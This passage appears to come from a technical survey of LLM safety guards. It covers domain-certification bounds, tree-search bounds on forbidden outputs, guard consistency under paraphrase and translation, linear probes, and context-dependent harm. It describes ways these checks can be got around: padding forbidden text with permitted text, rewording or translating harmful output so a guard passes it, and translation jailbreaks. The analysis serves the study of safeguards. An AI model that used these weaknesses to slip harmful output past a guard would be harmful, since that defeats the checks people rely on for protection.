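The proof has two cases. If the rule rejects y for this prompt, the system never returns y, so the bound holds. If the rule accepts y, then L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN) · G(y). The main model writes y with probability L(y | x) on each attempt, so each of the T attempts adds at most 2^(kN) · G(y) to the chance of returning it. The bound doesn't depend on x, so it covers all prompts.

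Under this rule, some familiar attacks make rejection more likely. For example, a prompt that begins "Repeat after me" makes the main model almost certain to write the text that follows, which raises the ratio and causes a rejection. To get a particular forbidden text accepted, an attacker needs a prompt under which the main model is unlikely to write it.

### One forbidden text or all of them

If k = 2, the system gets one attempt, and the guide gives each token of a 20-token forbidden text a probability of 0.01, then G(y) is 0.01²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰. Since 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 × 10¹², the probability that the system writes this text is at most about 1.1 × 10⁻²⁸ for any prompt.

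An operator usually wants to know how likely the system is to write *any* forbidden text. Adding up the bounds for all forbidden texts of 20 tokens gives

Σ M(y | x) ≤ 2⁴⁰ · Σ G(y).

The sum on the right is the guide's total probability of writing a forbidden text of that length. Since no probability can exceed 1, the bound is informative only if this total is below 2⁻⁴⁰ (about 9 × 10⁻¹³), which is less than one forbidden text per trillion samples. Nobody could confirm a rate that low by sampling, and the total can't be assumed to be zero, because an ordinary language model gives every token some probability.

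The system can write a forbidden text every time even when every atomic certificate is correct, so the weakness isn't just a side effect of adding up many bounds. Suppose that some prompt makes the main model choose evenly among 25 tokens at each of the 20 steps, and that every resulting text is forbidden. Each of these 25²⁰ (about 9 × 10²⁷) texts has a probability of 0.04²⁰, or about 1.1 × 10⁻²⁸. If the guide gives each token a probability of 0.01, the ratio is exactly 4 per token, and the rule accepts every text. Harmful advice can be worded in many ways, so an attacker could look for prompts that produce varied wording.

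Emde and colleagues acknowledge that the sum is intractable because F is enormous and hard to describe precisely, so they instead check the domain certificate on a finite dataset of forbidden texts. But in advising operators, they overlook the difference between bounding the probability of one text and bounding that of a set. For a service that handles 10 requests per second and can tolerate one response from the dataset per year, they recommend an ε of about 10⁻⁹. The service handles about 315 million requests a year, so this ε meets the target if the dataset contains one text. If it contains 10,000, the certificate allows up to about 3,150 forbidden responses a year.

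The rule also averages over the whole answer, so permitted text can offset forbidden text. With k = 2, an answer may use an average of two doublings per token. In the earlier example, a medical token uses one, leaving one for other tokens, while a tax-fraud token uses about 3.3. The system would reject 20 tokens about tax fraud on their own but accept them in an answer that also contains 27 tokens of ordinary medical advice, provided that the probabilities per token stay the same.

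Emde and colleagues discuss a similar attack, in which the main model starts its answer with a string to which the guide assigns high probability. They reply that the guide was not trained on instructions for building a bomb and so is very unlikely to produce them. This does not address the attack, because the main model writes the answer and the guide only scores it. Their better reply is that the attacker can't see the guide's scores and learns only whether the system accepted an answer.

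### Tests in three domains

| | Shakespeare | Computer science news | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B |
| Size of guide (parameters) | 33.7 million | 109.3 million | 184 million |
| Permitted text | Shakespeare's plays | Newsgroup articles on computing | PubMedQA, with about 200,000 questions and answers |
| Forbidden samples | Film reviews, other modern English and a Bible | The same, plus newsgroup articles on other subjects | Questions and answers on non-medical subjects |

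The researchers set k so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of permitted texts. With this setting, 95% of the forbidden samples in each of the three domains had an atomic certificate below 10⁻¹⁰. In the medical domain, the median certificate was about 24 orders of magnitude below the probability that the unguarded model gave the same text after an ordinary prompt. The median gap was even larger in the other two domains.

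These numbers are tiny partly because of the length of the texts. In the Shakespeare and news tests, each answer had 128 tokens. Even if an unguarded model gave each token a probability of 0.5, it would produce a particular text of that length with a probability of only about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. The certificates are valuable because they hold for every prompt, including one that tells the model to repeat the text.

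The rule also identified the subject well, rejecting 99% of the forbidden medical-test samples and only 1% of the permitted ones at k = 5.35. However, this k allows a ratio of about 41 per token, so for 20-token answers the bound on the whole set is informative only if the guide's total probability of forbidden text is below about 6 × 10⁻³³.

The system rejects more permitted answers when the certificate is tighter. On the medical dataset, it rejected 15% of them at a domain certificate of 10⁻⁵. The researchers also scored the system on the PubMedQA benchmark, counting a question as correct only if the main model chose the right option and the system accepted the correct written answer. The score was 73.4% with no certificate, 66.7% at 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% at 10⁻¹⁰. Allowing five attempts instead of one roughly halved the false rejections when k was above 2, while raising the bound only by a factor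 of five.

The forbidden medical-test samples were fairly easy to recognise. Emde and colleagues removed answers that could also have been medical, such as "10 million people every year", and focused on answers of at least 10 tokens. This is reasonable for testing whether the guide can recognise a subject, but a domain certificate on the remaining samples doesn't cover the ambiguous ones.

### Harm inside the permitted domain

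Defining the permitted domain avoids the need to collect a sample of every kind of harmful writing, which nobody can do. A hospital, for example, can collect a large sample of medical writing instead. The guide doesn't need examples of tax fraud or bomb-making to give such text a low probability, so the method can cover kinds of off-topic harm that the operator never thought of.

The forbidden set F contains only outputs outside the permitted domain, so if that domain is medicine, F can't include bad medical advice. An answer that recommends ten times the safe dose may differ from the correct answer by a single zero, and a small guide model trained on medical text would probably assign them similar probabilities. Emde and colleagues say that their guide may be unable to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, and that the method can probably "shush" a model but not align it.

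Errors also occur because the guide does not receive the prompt. "Once a year" is a reasonable answer from a tax chatbot to a question about filing reports but bad advice about how often to shower, and the guide gives it the same probability in both cases. The researchers suggest training the main model to repeat the subject of the question in its answer.

If the guide gave every forbidden text zero probability, the bound for the whole set would also be zero, whatever the prompt. A guide limited to sentences from an approved list would achieve this, but then the chatbot could only use those sentences. At the other extreme, a general-purpose assistant is supposed to discuss almost everything, so a certificate based on subject would exclude very little.

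### Adding up the tree of possible outputs

*BEAVER*, first released in December 2025, bounds the total probability of forbidden outputs for a single prompt. The rule that forbids them must be decidable. The possible outputs form a tree in which each branch adds one token and has a known probability.

In the paper's toy example, a user asks for a list of files and the model writes a computer command. The rule forbids commands that delete files, change permissions or open the password file. The search repeatedly takes the most probable unfinished branch and runs the model once to get the probabilities of the next token. After eight runs, it has found permitted commands with total probability 0.58 and a forbidden one with probability 0.09. The other 0.33 belongs to unfinished branches. The probability of a forbidden command is therefore at least 0.09, and at most 0.09 + 0.33 = 0.42 if every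 unfinished branch ends in a forbidden command.

More generally, if V is the total probability of the forbidden outputs found so far and U is that of the unexplored branches, then

V ≤ P(forbidden) ≤ V + U.

The upper bound holds at every stage of the search because each possible output has either been checked or lies beyond exactly one unexplored branch, and a branch's probability equals the total probability of the outputs beyond it. These are probabilities of texts the model can write, unlike the coverage of a Gaussian mixture fitted to activations.

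A command that starts by deleting files is forbidden however it ends, so the search can count the whole branch as forbidden at once. In the toy example, this would save three runs and raise the lower bound to 0.17. The paper also proves that exploring the most probable branch first is the fastest way to reduce every unexplored branch to a chosen size.

The first version included a test on mathematics problems. With at most 100 runs of the model per problem, the search bounded Qwen3-4B's average probability of a correct answer between 34.3% and 35.6%. Random sampling with the same limit gave bounds of 34.1% and 43.3%.

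A later version focuses on safety. It uses five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and 300 adversarial prompts per task. In the table, a prompt is "risky" if the search proves that forbidden outputs have a total probability above 10%, and "safe" if it proves the total is below 10%. Each range covers the five models.

| | Leaked addresses | Insecure code | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden outputs | Any of 3,294 email addresses from the Enron company's leaked mail | C or C++ code that matches a list of insecure patterns | Text that scores 0.5 or more on a toxicity classifier at any point |
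| Maximum length | 16 tokens | 32 tokens | 32 tokens |
| Risky prompts | 145–162 | 97–155 | 54–281 |
| Safe prompts | 86–151 | 19–59 | 0–142 |
| Undecided prompts | 0–52 | 120–161 | 18–133 |

With the same compute limit, the search proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as random sampling did for toxic text, and 1.2 times as many for insecure code. For leaked addresses, the two methods gave almost the same results, but sampling needed about 13 times as many runs.

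The method is much better at proving that a model is dangerous than at proving that forbidden outputs are rare. A "safe" prompt can still produce a forbidden output almost one time in ten. The upper bound can't fall below the total probability of the unexplored branches. For Qwen3-4B on insecure code, those branches still accounted for 15% of the probability on average after about 6,100 runs per prompt. Each tenfold reduction in the size of the branches left unexplored took five to seven times as many runs.

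The bounds depend on how the model picks its tokens. The main results assume plain sampling. When Qwen3-4B always picked the most probable token instead, the number of risky prompts for toxic text fell from 52 to 31.

When a model reasons before answering, the reasoning is too long for the search to cover, so *BEAVER* samples a piece of reasoning and bounds only the short answer that follows. For one such model, nine of ten code prompts were risky after some samples of reasoning and safe after others.

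The three rules differ in how well they match the harm. The rule for addresses is exact, but it ignores every private address that isn't on the list. The rule for code misses any bug that doesn't match a known pattern. The rule for toxic text uses a classifier's score, so the result depends on the threshold. In an earlier test with 318 prompts, raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B from 243 to 201. The rule also applies to every opening of a text, so the text counts as toxic if a quoted insult reaches the threshold, even if the next sentence condemns the insult.

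### Harmful answers to a fixed prompt

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, from July 2026, also searches the tree for a single prompt, but it prioritises branches that are probable and whose activations point in a direction associated with harm. The researchers compute this direction in the same way as the refusal direction, from 64 harmful answers and 64 harmless ones. If the direction is a poor guide to harm, the search finds less, but the result is still sound because the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds always add up to a lower bound on the total probability of harmful answers.

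A lower bound can prove that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. The paper's upper bounds come from ordinary sampling and hold with 95% confidence. When Llama-3.2-3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive in one test, random sampling found no harmful answers, which gave an upper bound of 5.2%. The search found harmful answers with a total probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁷, or one in 2.4 million. The true probability could be anywhere between these figures, which differ by a factor of more than 100,000.

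The search's lower bound can also be far below the true probability when harmful answers are common. For a request for ways to rob a bank, sampling from Llama-3.1-8B put the probability of a harmful answer between 2.4% and 20.7%. With the same budget, the search proved only that it was at least 4 × 10⁻⁹.

The method works with any test of whether an answer is harmful, including a classifier or a human judge. In most of the experiments, the test looks for any word from a short list. An answer about the explosive counts as harmful if it names any of three acids, one about hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi if it names any of three software tools, and one about robbing a bank if it contains a word such as "gun", "fire" or "tunnel".

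The bounds are correct, but they apply to the probability of certain words. By this standard, one answer counted as harmful warns that hacking is illegal and then mentions Scapy, a general-purpose tool for working with network traffic. A refusal that said bank robbers with a gun get longer prison sentences would also count, but a detailed plan that avoided the listed words would not.

### What each bound covers

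| | Emde and colleagues | *BEAVER* | *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | All | One at a time | One at a time |
| Outputs | Each forbidden text separately, checked on a sample | All forbidden outputs together, up to 16 or 32 tokens | All harmful outputs together, up to 128 tokens |
| Bound on forbidden outputs | Proved upper bound | Proved lower and upper bounds | Proved lower bound, upper bound with 95% confidence |
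| What decides that an output is forbidden | Its subject, as labelled in a dataset | A list of addresses, code patterns or a toxicity classifier | Usually a list of words |

Sampling can extend a result for one prompt to a population of prompts. *BEAVER* reports with 95% confidence that at least 46% of its adversarial prompts for insecure code are risky for Llama-3.3-70B. This bound applies to the population the researchers built from templates, not to prompts a future attacker might write.

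Ideally, an operator would have a proved upper bound covering all prompts and all forbidden outputs together. Combining the two approaches could in principle provide one. The guide in domain certification takes no prompt, so a single search of its tree would bound its total probability of forbidden text, and the theorem would extend that bound to every prompt. In the 20-token example, however, the guide's total has to be below 9 × 10⁻¹³. Even in the search's best case, short email addresses from Qwen3-4B, it left an average of 0.4% of the probability unresolved, more than four billion times that limit.

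## Rewording: when the label changes and the meaning does not

If a bound covers only the outputs that a classifier labels forbidden, rewording a harmful text can change its label, so that the bound no longer covers it even though the text does the same harm.

A good definition would put every wording of a text on the same side of the boundary. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, state this requirement for a guard G. If a₀ is a text and a₁, …, aₙ are *paraphrases*, rewordings that keep its meaning, then

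label(G(aᵢ)) = label(G(a₀)) for every i.

### Why the rule can't cover every small edit

A rule that no slight edit may change the label would be easier to check, but no useful guard could satisfy it. Changing one word can make a harmful text harmless, as in the question about killing a person. A series of single-word edits can turn any text into any other, so a guard that satisfied the rule would have to block everything or nothing.

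Counting small changes in meaning instead of words leads to a similar problem. Consider this chain of questions:

1. How much of this medicine would kill an adult?
2. How much of this medicine could kill an adult?
3. How much of this medicine could harm an adult?
4. How much of this medicine is too much for an adult?
5. How much of this medicine is safe for an adult?
6. How much of this medicine should an adult take?

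Many people would consider each question nearly the same as the one before it. But the first is about a fatal dose, and the answer to the last is printed on the packet. If every neighbouring pair had the same label, the first and last questions would too. A guard that blocks the first and passes the last must therefore give different labels to two neighbouring questions that are nearly the same.

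A smooth score doesn't avoid this. If each step changes the score by at most 0.1, getting from 0.9 to 0.1 takes at least eight steps, but any threshold between those values still separates two neighbours.

If A means exactly the same as B, and B exactly the same as C, then A means exactly the same as C. A chain of true paraphrases therefore never reaches a text with a different meaning, and the original requirement still holds. In practice, people and models judge whether texts mean nearly the same, and a chain of near-paraphrases can reach a different meaning, so we should expect some changed verdicts near the boundary. Only changed verdicts far from the boundary count against a guard. Certificates against word changes have a related limit, since changing enough words can make any harmful request harmless.

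A guard can also satisfy the requirement by giving every text the same label. *Consistent but Dangerous* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that answer questions about medical images. The model least affected by rewording changed its answer only 1.5% of the time, but the paper classified 98.5% of that model's cases as dangerous because the answers were not grounded in the image.

### Six guards and their paraphrases

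Pinneri and Louizos tested the large and small versions of three open guards: Meta's Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. Each gives a model's reply a safety score from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as unsafe. The small language model Qwen 1.5 4B wrote replies to prompts from ToxiGen, reworded each reply and judged which rewordings kept the meaning. The table shows the share of replies for which at least one paraphrase got the opposite label from the original, grouped by the original reply's score.

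| Guard | Confidently unsafe (0–0.25) | In between | Confidently safe (0.75–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.3% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.8% |
| Granite Guardian, 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.1% |
| Granite Guardian, 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.6% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.5% |

The chain argument predicts changes in the middle column. The first column is more worrying, because these guards rated a reply unsafe with high confidence and then passed a rewording of it.

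These rates look worse than the guards' average behaviour because one changed label is enough to count a whole set. If each of ten paraphrases had an independent 5% chance of changing label, about 40% of sets would count. The unsafe group also probably contained few replies, judging by round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75%.

Some of the paraphrases probably changed the meaning too. In a standard collection of sentence pairs, only 64% of those the Qwen judge accepted had a human similarity rating of at least 4 out of 5. A much stricter setting raised this to 92% but discarded more than nine in ten true paraphrases. In one example, Llama Guard's score falls from 0.50 for "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" to 0.02 for "They should go back to their own country." The second sentence is arguably worse, so a different score may be correct.

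The researchers also compared human-written refusals, which are safe however they are worded. The larger Llama Guard gave each refusal an average score above 0.95. But after at least one prompt, "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that" scored 0.96 lower than a longer refusal, so the guard rated a plain refusal as almost certainly unsafe.

### Training a guard to be consistent

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give all the paraphrases in a set the same score. They chose a target p̂ for each set and minimised

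(1/n) Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂|,

where pᵢ is the guard's score for paraphrase i. This needs no human labels because the target comes from the guard's own scores. If most scores are low and some are much higher, the target is the 25th percentile. If most are high and some are much lower, it is the 75th, and for a symmetrical set it is the 40th. For scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.25, 0.7 and 0.9, the target is 0.2, so training mainly pulls down the two high scores.

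The average rate of changed labels fell by 45% to 81%, depending on the guard, and by about 58% overall. Accuracy on BeaverTails rose by one to three percentage points for five of the six guards and hardly changed for the sixth. Using the mean score as the target often reduced label changes even more, but it pushed scores towards "safe" and lowered accuracy.

Consistent labels could still be wrong. After training, the small ShieldGemma had the lowest average rate of label changes, at 6.5%, but it classified only 49% of BeaverTails examples correctly.

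The 58% is also hard to interpret because each guard's average is the unweighted mean of the rates for the three score groups, however many replies each group contains. Temperature scaling shows how this can mislead. It divides a score's log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), by a positive constant, which never moves the score across 0.5 and so can't change any label. Yet it reduced ShieldGemma's rate in the middle group from 50% to 3% by moving replies between groups. Consistency training also moves replies between groups, so part of its measured benefit may have the same cause.

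The researchers also tried styles not used in the guards' training, such as legal language and pirate talk. For confidently unsafe replies, the rate of label changes fell for all six guards, to between 17% and 37%. For confidently safe replies, it rose for three of them.

Newer guards may be much steadier. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested 19 guards that decide whether an AI agent's next action is safe. They reworded the user's request without changing the action, the history or the correct label. For comparison, they also measured how often verdicts changed when they altered only the spacing. Rewording in English changed at most 1.4 percentage points more verdicts than altering the spacing did for any general-purpose model used as a guard. Models trained specifically as agent guards were less steady, with average increases of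 1.3 to 3.5 points.

These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2025. Demirkiran and Ernstberger counted individual verdicts rather than sets with at least one change. The guards also received the unchanged action, and could often judge it without relying on the request.

### Probes that learned their training sets

Linear probes and other small classifiers do well on new examples from the dataset they were trained on. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is because the classifiers detect harm. They trained classifiers on the last-layer activations of seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmless examples came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTails or ForbiddenQuestions. Each range in the table covers the seven models.

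| Accuracy on | Trained with BeaverTails | Trained with ForbiddenQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| New examples from the training datasets | 99.2–100% | 98.8–99.4% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 79.2–87.6% | 89.0–95.2% |
| HarmBench (harmful) | 10.5–30.5% | 0.0–7.5% |
| AdvBench (harmful) | 12.1–43.4% | 0.4–15.2% |

The 0.0% means that a probe on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model passed every harmful request from HarmBench that it was tested on.

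A much simpler classifier that only counts words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on familiar data, and usually above 95%. A probe's high accuracy on familiar data is therefore weak evidence that it detects anything deeper than vocabulary.

To separate form from meaning, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in harmful prompts with harmless ones and keep the grammar. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions, but at most 17% when GPT-4o also changed the phrasing. The probes had depended heavily on phrasing. Vocabulary also mattered, since probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which contain alarming words.

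The researchers reworded only the harmless versions. They did not measure how often a probe stops flagging a harmful prompt after a paraphrase, which would be the most direct test of the requirement.

### Did the training pairs cause the collapse?

The choice of datasets may explain part of the collapse. Alpaca contains instructions and ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, so a probe could separate the two by learning that questions are harmful and instructions are harmless. Such a probe would label almost all of AdvBench's harmful instructions as harmless. It would also do well on Dolly's harmless instructions. The results for ForbiddenQuestions are close to this pattern.

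This can't be the whole explanation, because Dolly also includes many questions, and the probes left most of it unflagged. In the word-replacement experiment, some probes were trained on Alpaca and AdvBench, which both consist of instructions. They still flagged about three-quarters of the harmless versions of AdvBench prompts, so they must have picked up other features of AdvBench's style. GPT-4o's rephrasing may then have made those prompts look more like Alpaca, which an earlier OpenAI model wrote.

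When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models correctly classified at least 96.5% of each harmful test set and almost all the harmless prompts. The probes had failed to extract a distinction that the models could make.

### When both classes use the same words

Better training data should help if the datasets were part of the problem. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest, whose 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts share alarming words such as "kill". Tsatsos tested each probe on a type of prompt it had not seen, together with the contrasting prompts for that type, and then tried the probes on 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones from OR-Bench.

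In the table, AUROC again measures how reliably unsafe prompts score higher than safe ones. The text-only classifier uses short sequences of letters, not activations.

| | AUROC on XSTest | AUROC on OR-Bench | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | – |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
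| Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |

On XSTest, the probes beat the text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20, so they detect something beyond the wording. On OR-Bench, the margin ranges from 0.20 for the largest model to 0.03 for Llama, which may be too small to be a real difference.

The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, but 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful. They seem to detect partly whether a request sounds dangerous. (The labels come from OR-Bench's own moderation process, so some of these prompts may be less harmless than the label suggests.)

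The threshold carried over even less well than the ranking. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. A half-space defined on one dataset can miss most of the harmful prompts in another, even when its direction still ranks prompts better than chance.

### Reusing a probe on a new model

A region of activation space is specific to one model, and further training shifts the activations. To test how much this matters, Tsatsos applied each probe unchanged to two further-trained versions of its model. One was the developer's chat version, and the other was trained on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model.

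The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt turned by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench.

A probe's score w · h + b depends only on an activation's position along w. If the safe and unsafe prompts formed two equally sized round Gaussian clouds, and the direction turned by an angle θ, the probe would keep cos θ of the separation between them. At 30° it would keep 87%, which would only lower an AUROC of 0.90 to about 0.87. On the models trained with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the angles predict.

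The boundary was less stable. At the same threshold, the probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful on those successors, compared with 29% to 42% on the original models. An auditor could probably reuse the direction but would have to choose a new threshold.

### Asking the model to classify before reading the probe

Models classify prompts well when asked, so a probe might work better if it reads the activation just after the model is asked to classify the input. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) add a short instruction after the user's message, telling the model to start its response by naming the input's class. The probe reads the activation at the end of this instruction. The system then discards the instruction and generates its reply as usual.

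They tested this on 13 datasets, nine of which contain harmful inputs, and always left the tested dataset out of training. To find out which part of the instruction matters, they also tried meaningless class names, "A" and "B", and an unrelated fact about the ocean. The table gives averages over the nine datasets.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in AUROC, unrelated fact | −0.001 | +0.001 | +0.013 |
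| Change in AUROC, classes "A" and "B" | +0.036 | +0.012 | +0.027 |
| Change in AUROC, "malicious" and "benign" | +0.038 | +0.006 | +0.032 |
| Harmful inputs caught at 1% false alarms, no instruction | 31% | 30% | 18% |
| The same, classes "A" and "B" | 23% | 34% | 35% |
| The same, "malicious" and "benign" | 51% | 35% | 42% |

Meaningless labels improved the ranking about as much as real labels did, so David and Fomin do not claim that the probe detects harmfulness. Real labels did help at the strict threshold on Llama and Gemma, but the probes still missed about half or more of the harmful inputs.

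On Gemma, the instruction seems to work by aligning the directions that separate each source of attacks from harmless text. The average cosine between these directions rose from 0.18, almost a right angle, to 0.90 with the instruction, which makes a single flat boundary much more plausible.

These results also support the suspicion about training data. Even without the instruction, the Llama probe had an AUROC of 0.81 on HarmBench after training on the other datasets. Wang and colleagues' probes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model caught only 7.5% or 29% of HarmBench. These measures differ, because AUROC does not depend on a threshold. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, David and Fomin's probe caught 24% of HarmBench without the instruction and 45% with it, so a probe can rank unfamiliar harm fairly well and still define the unsafe region poorly.

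### Translation as rewording

A faithful translation changes the words but keeps the meaning, so the label should stay the same. Demirkiran and Ernstberger translated the users' requests in their test into five languages. Among the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, translation changed a larger share of verdicts than altered spacing did, by an average of 1.5 percentage points for French, 2.1 for German, 3.1 for Turkish, 4.2 for Swahili and 4.4 for Amharic. The verdicts of large commercial models barely changed.

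Of these guards, Gemini 3.8 Flash's verdicts changed least after translation, but they also stayed the same when the researchers withheld the request. Its stability therefore shows that it ignored the request in this test, not that it understood all five languages. ShieldAgent's verdicts changed most, but it wrongly blocked fewer harmless actions after translation.

Labels change more often when the guard has to judge the translated text itself. *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026) compared five language models' labels for about 4,500 items in Urdu and in English translation. Between 15.9% and 31.6% of the labels differed, though some of these changes may have been between "hate" and "offensive", which both count as harmful. Fewer items, 2.4% to 9.9%, were caught as harmful in English but missed in Urdu. These figures depend on the quality of the translation.

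Ordinary benchmarks may not reveal such problems. In *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, on its more lenient setting, scored 91.1 in Arabic and 89.4 in English. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Sabadin, Harding and Kingston gave five open systems a harder test in 11 languages, in which hateful and harmless sentences share the same words. For example, "queer" appears both in an insult and in "We fought hard for queer rights." In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did worse than individual native speakers. Even the more capable systems were close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters.

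Sabadin and colleagues also found that the language a system interprets worst can look the most fairly treated if a report covers only false alarms. A guard that recognises little in a language seldom blocks anything in it, so people using that language get few false alarms but also little protection.

Adding translations to the training data helps only if they include both harmful and harmless examples. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that a guard trained in English missed many more harmful prompts after they were translated. When the developers first added translations of only the harmful examples, the guard became almost certain that the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" was harmful. It had learned to treat the script as a sign of harm, much as a probe trained on harmful questions and harmless instructions could learn to detect questions instead of harm. The final version uses harmful prompts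 and their harmless counterparts in 46 languages.

### When a translation is not a true paraphrase

A chat model's own refusals can also depend on the prompt's language. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which translating unsafe prompts into languages with little training data raised their success rate against one model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. However, *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) concludes that translation alone no longer works.

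English is not always the safest language either. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million responses in ten languages from 61 model configurations (combinations of a model and its sampling settings). Twenty-two of the configurations gave more unsafe responses in English than in any other language.

To separate the possible causes, they modelled the probability of a safe response as

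σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]),

where σ is the sigmoid function. The model's general safety is θ, and δ adjusts it for the language. The prompt's difficulty in English is β, the general difficulty of the language is γ, and α determines how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. The remaining term, τ, measures how much harder this particular prompt is in this particular language. For example, if α = 1, θ + δ = 2, β = 0.5 and γ = 0, the probability of a safe response is 82% when τ = 0 and 62% when τ = 1.

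Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but a few bad translations had large effects. One turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", which is a different request, so a different response is not evidence of inconsistency. Native speakers found noticeable problems in 11% of the 945 translations they checked.

They also examined 30 prompts with perfect translations and extreme values of τ. They found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them, such as a reference to an American institution. For five of those, the native speaker found the translation less threatening, less specific, or more formal or casual than the original. A model that responded differently to those prompts was not necessarily inconsistent.

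## Context: when the same text is harmful in one setting and harmless in another

Paraphrasing a harmful text leaves it harmful, but the same text can be harmless in another setting. Suppose a chatbot correctly answers the question "How much of this medicine would kill an adult?" A poison-control nurse needs the figure to decide how urgently to treat a patient, but the same answer could be fatal for someone who said earlier in the conversation that they want to hurt themselves. In *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, Wu, Sun and colleagues built 14,000 test scenarios around this problem, in versions with and without information about the user.

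### The least error a text-only guard can make

Let p be the share of a text's uses in which it does harm. A guard that sees only the text has to treat all those uses alike. If it blocks the text, it is wrong in a share 1 − p of cases, and if it passes the text, it is wrong in a share p. Its error rate on this text is therefore at least

min(p, 1 − p).

Choosing at random doesn't help, because a guard that blocks the text with probability q has an error rate of q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, which lies between p and 1 − p. For a whole service, the lowest possible error rate is the average of min(p, 1 − p) over all texts, weighted by how often each one occurs. This limit applies to every classifier, ball or box that uses only the text, even with better training or a valid certificate.

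The error rate treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If 1,000 people ask about the fatal dose and 10 of them are in danger, a guard that always passes the answer is wrong only 1% of the time, which is the minimum, but each of those 10 mistakes could be a death. If we give a missed harm weight a and a needless block weight b, blocking is better when pa > (1 − p)b, where p is the share of askers in danger. Here p is 0.01, so blocking is better only if a missed harm is more than 99 times as bad as a needless block. A guard that blocks the answer also turns away 990 people who had a good reason to ask.

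Information about the setting can lower the limit. Suppose another text is harmful in 2 of its 50 uses in a hospital's system and in 38 of its 50 uses in a general chatbot. A text-only guard makes at least 40 mistakes in 100 uses. A guard that also receives the setting as input can pass the text in the hospital's system and block it in the chatbot, making 2 mistakes in the first and 12 in the second, for a total of 14. The information helps only if it changes the best verdict in at least one setting. If the text were harmful in 1 of the 50 hospital uses and 19 of the 50 chatbot uses, passing it would be best in both systems, and the guard would make 20 mistakes with or without the information.

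### How far context changes verdicts

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found in *CASE-Bench* that context substantially affected whether people judged a response to a query to be safe (p < 0.0001). According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page, the benchmark has 450 harmful-looking queries, each paired with one safe and one unsafe context, and about 21 people judged each pair.

Seven language models from 2023 and 2024 received the same contexts and agreed with the human majority on 78% to 89% of the pairs. If people's verdicts had always followed the intended context, each query would have been harmful in exactly half its settings, and a classifier that saw only the query could have been right at most 50% of the time. The models did better than that, so they were using the context. Sun and colleagues report that commercial models differed from people most noticeably in the safe contexts.

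The models in that test received a written description of the setting. *MCBench* (2026) gives small models sound and images instead, so they have to infer the setting. Even after the researchers gave them the two conditions to choose between, the models were right only 65% to 74% of the time. Because the models already had the conditions, the paper attributes the remaining errors to difficulty in checking those conditions against the evidence.

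There may be no evidence of a user's motive. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) collected 45 queries that could each have either a harmless or a malicious motive. For example, a request for classic jokes could come from a humorist compiling a book or from someone who wants to use them against a group of people.

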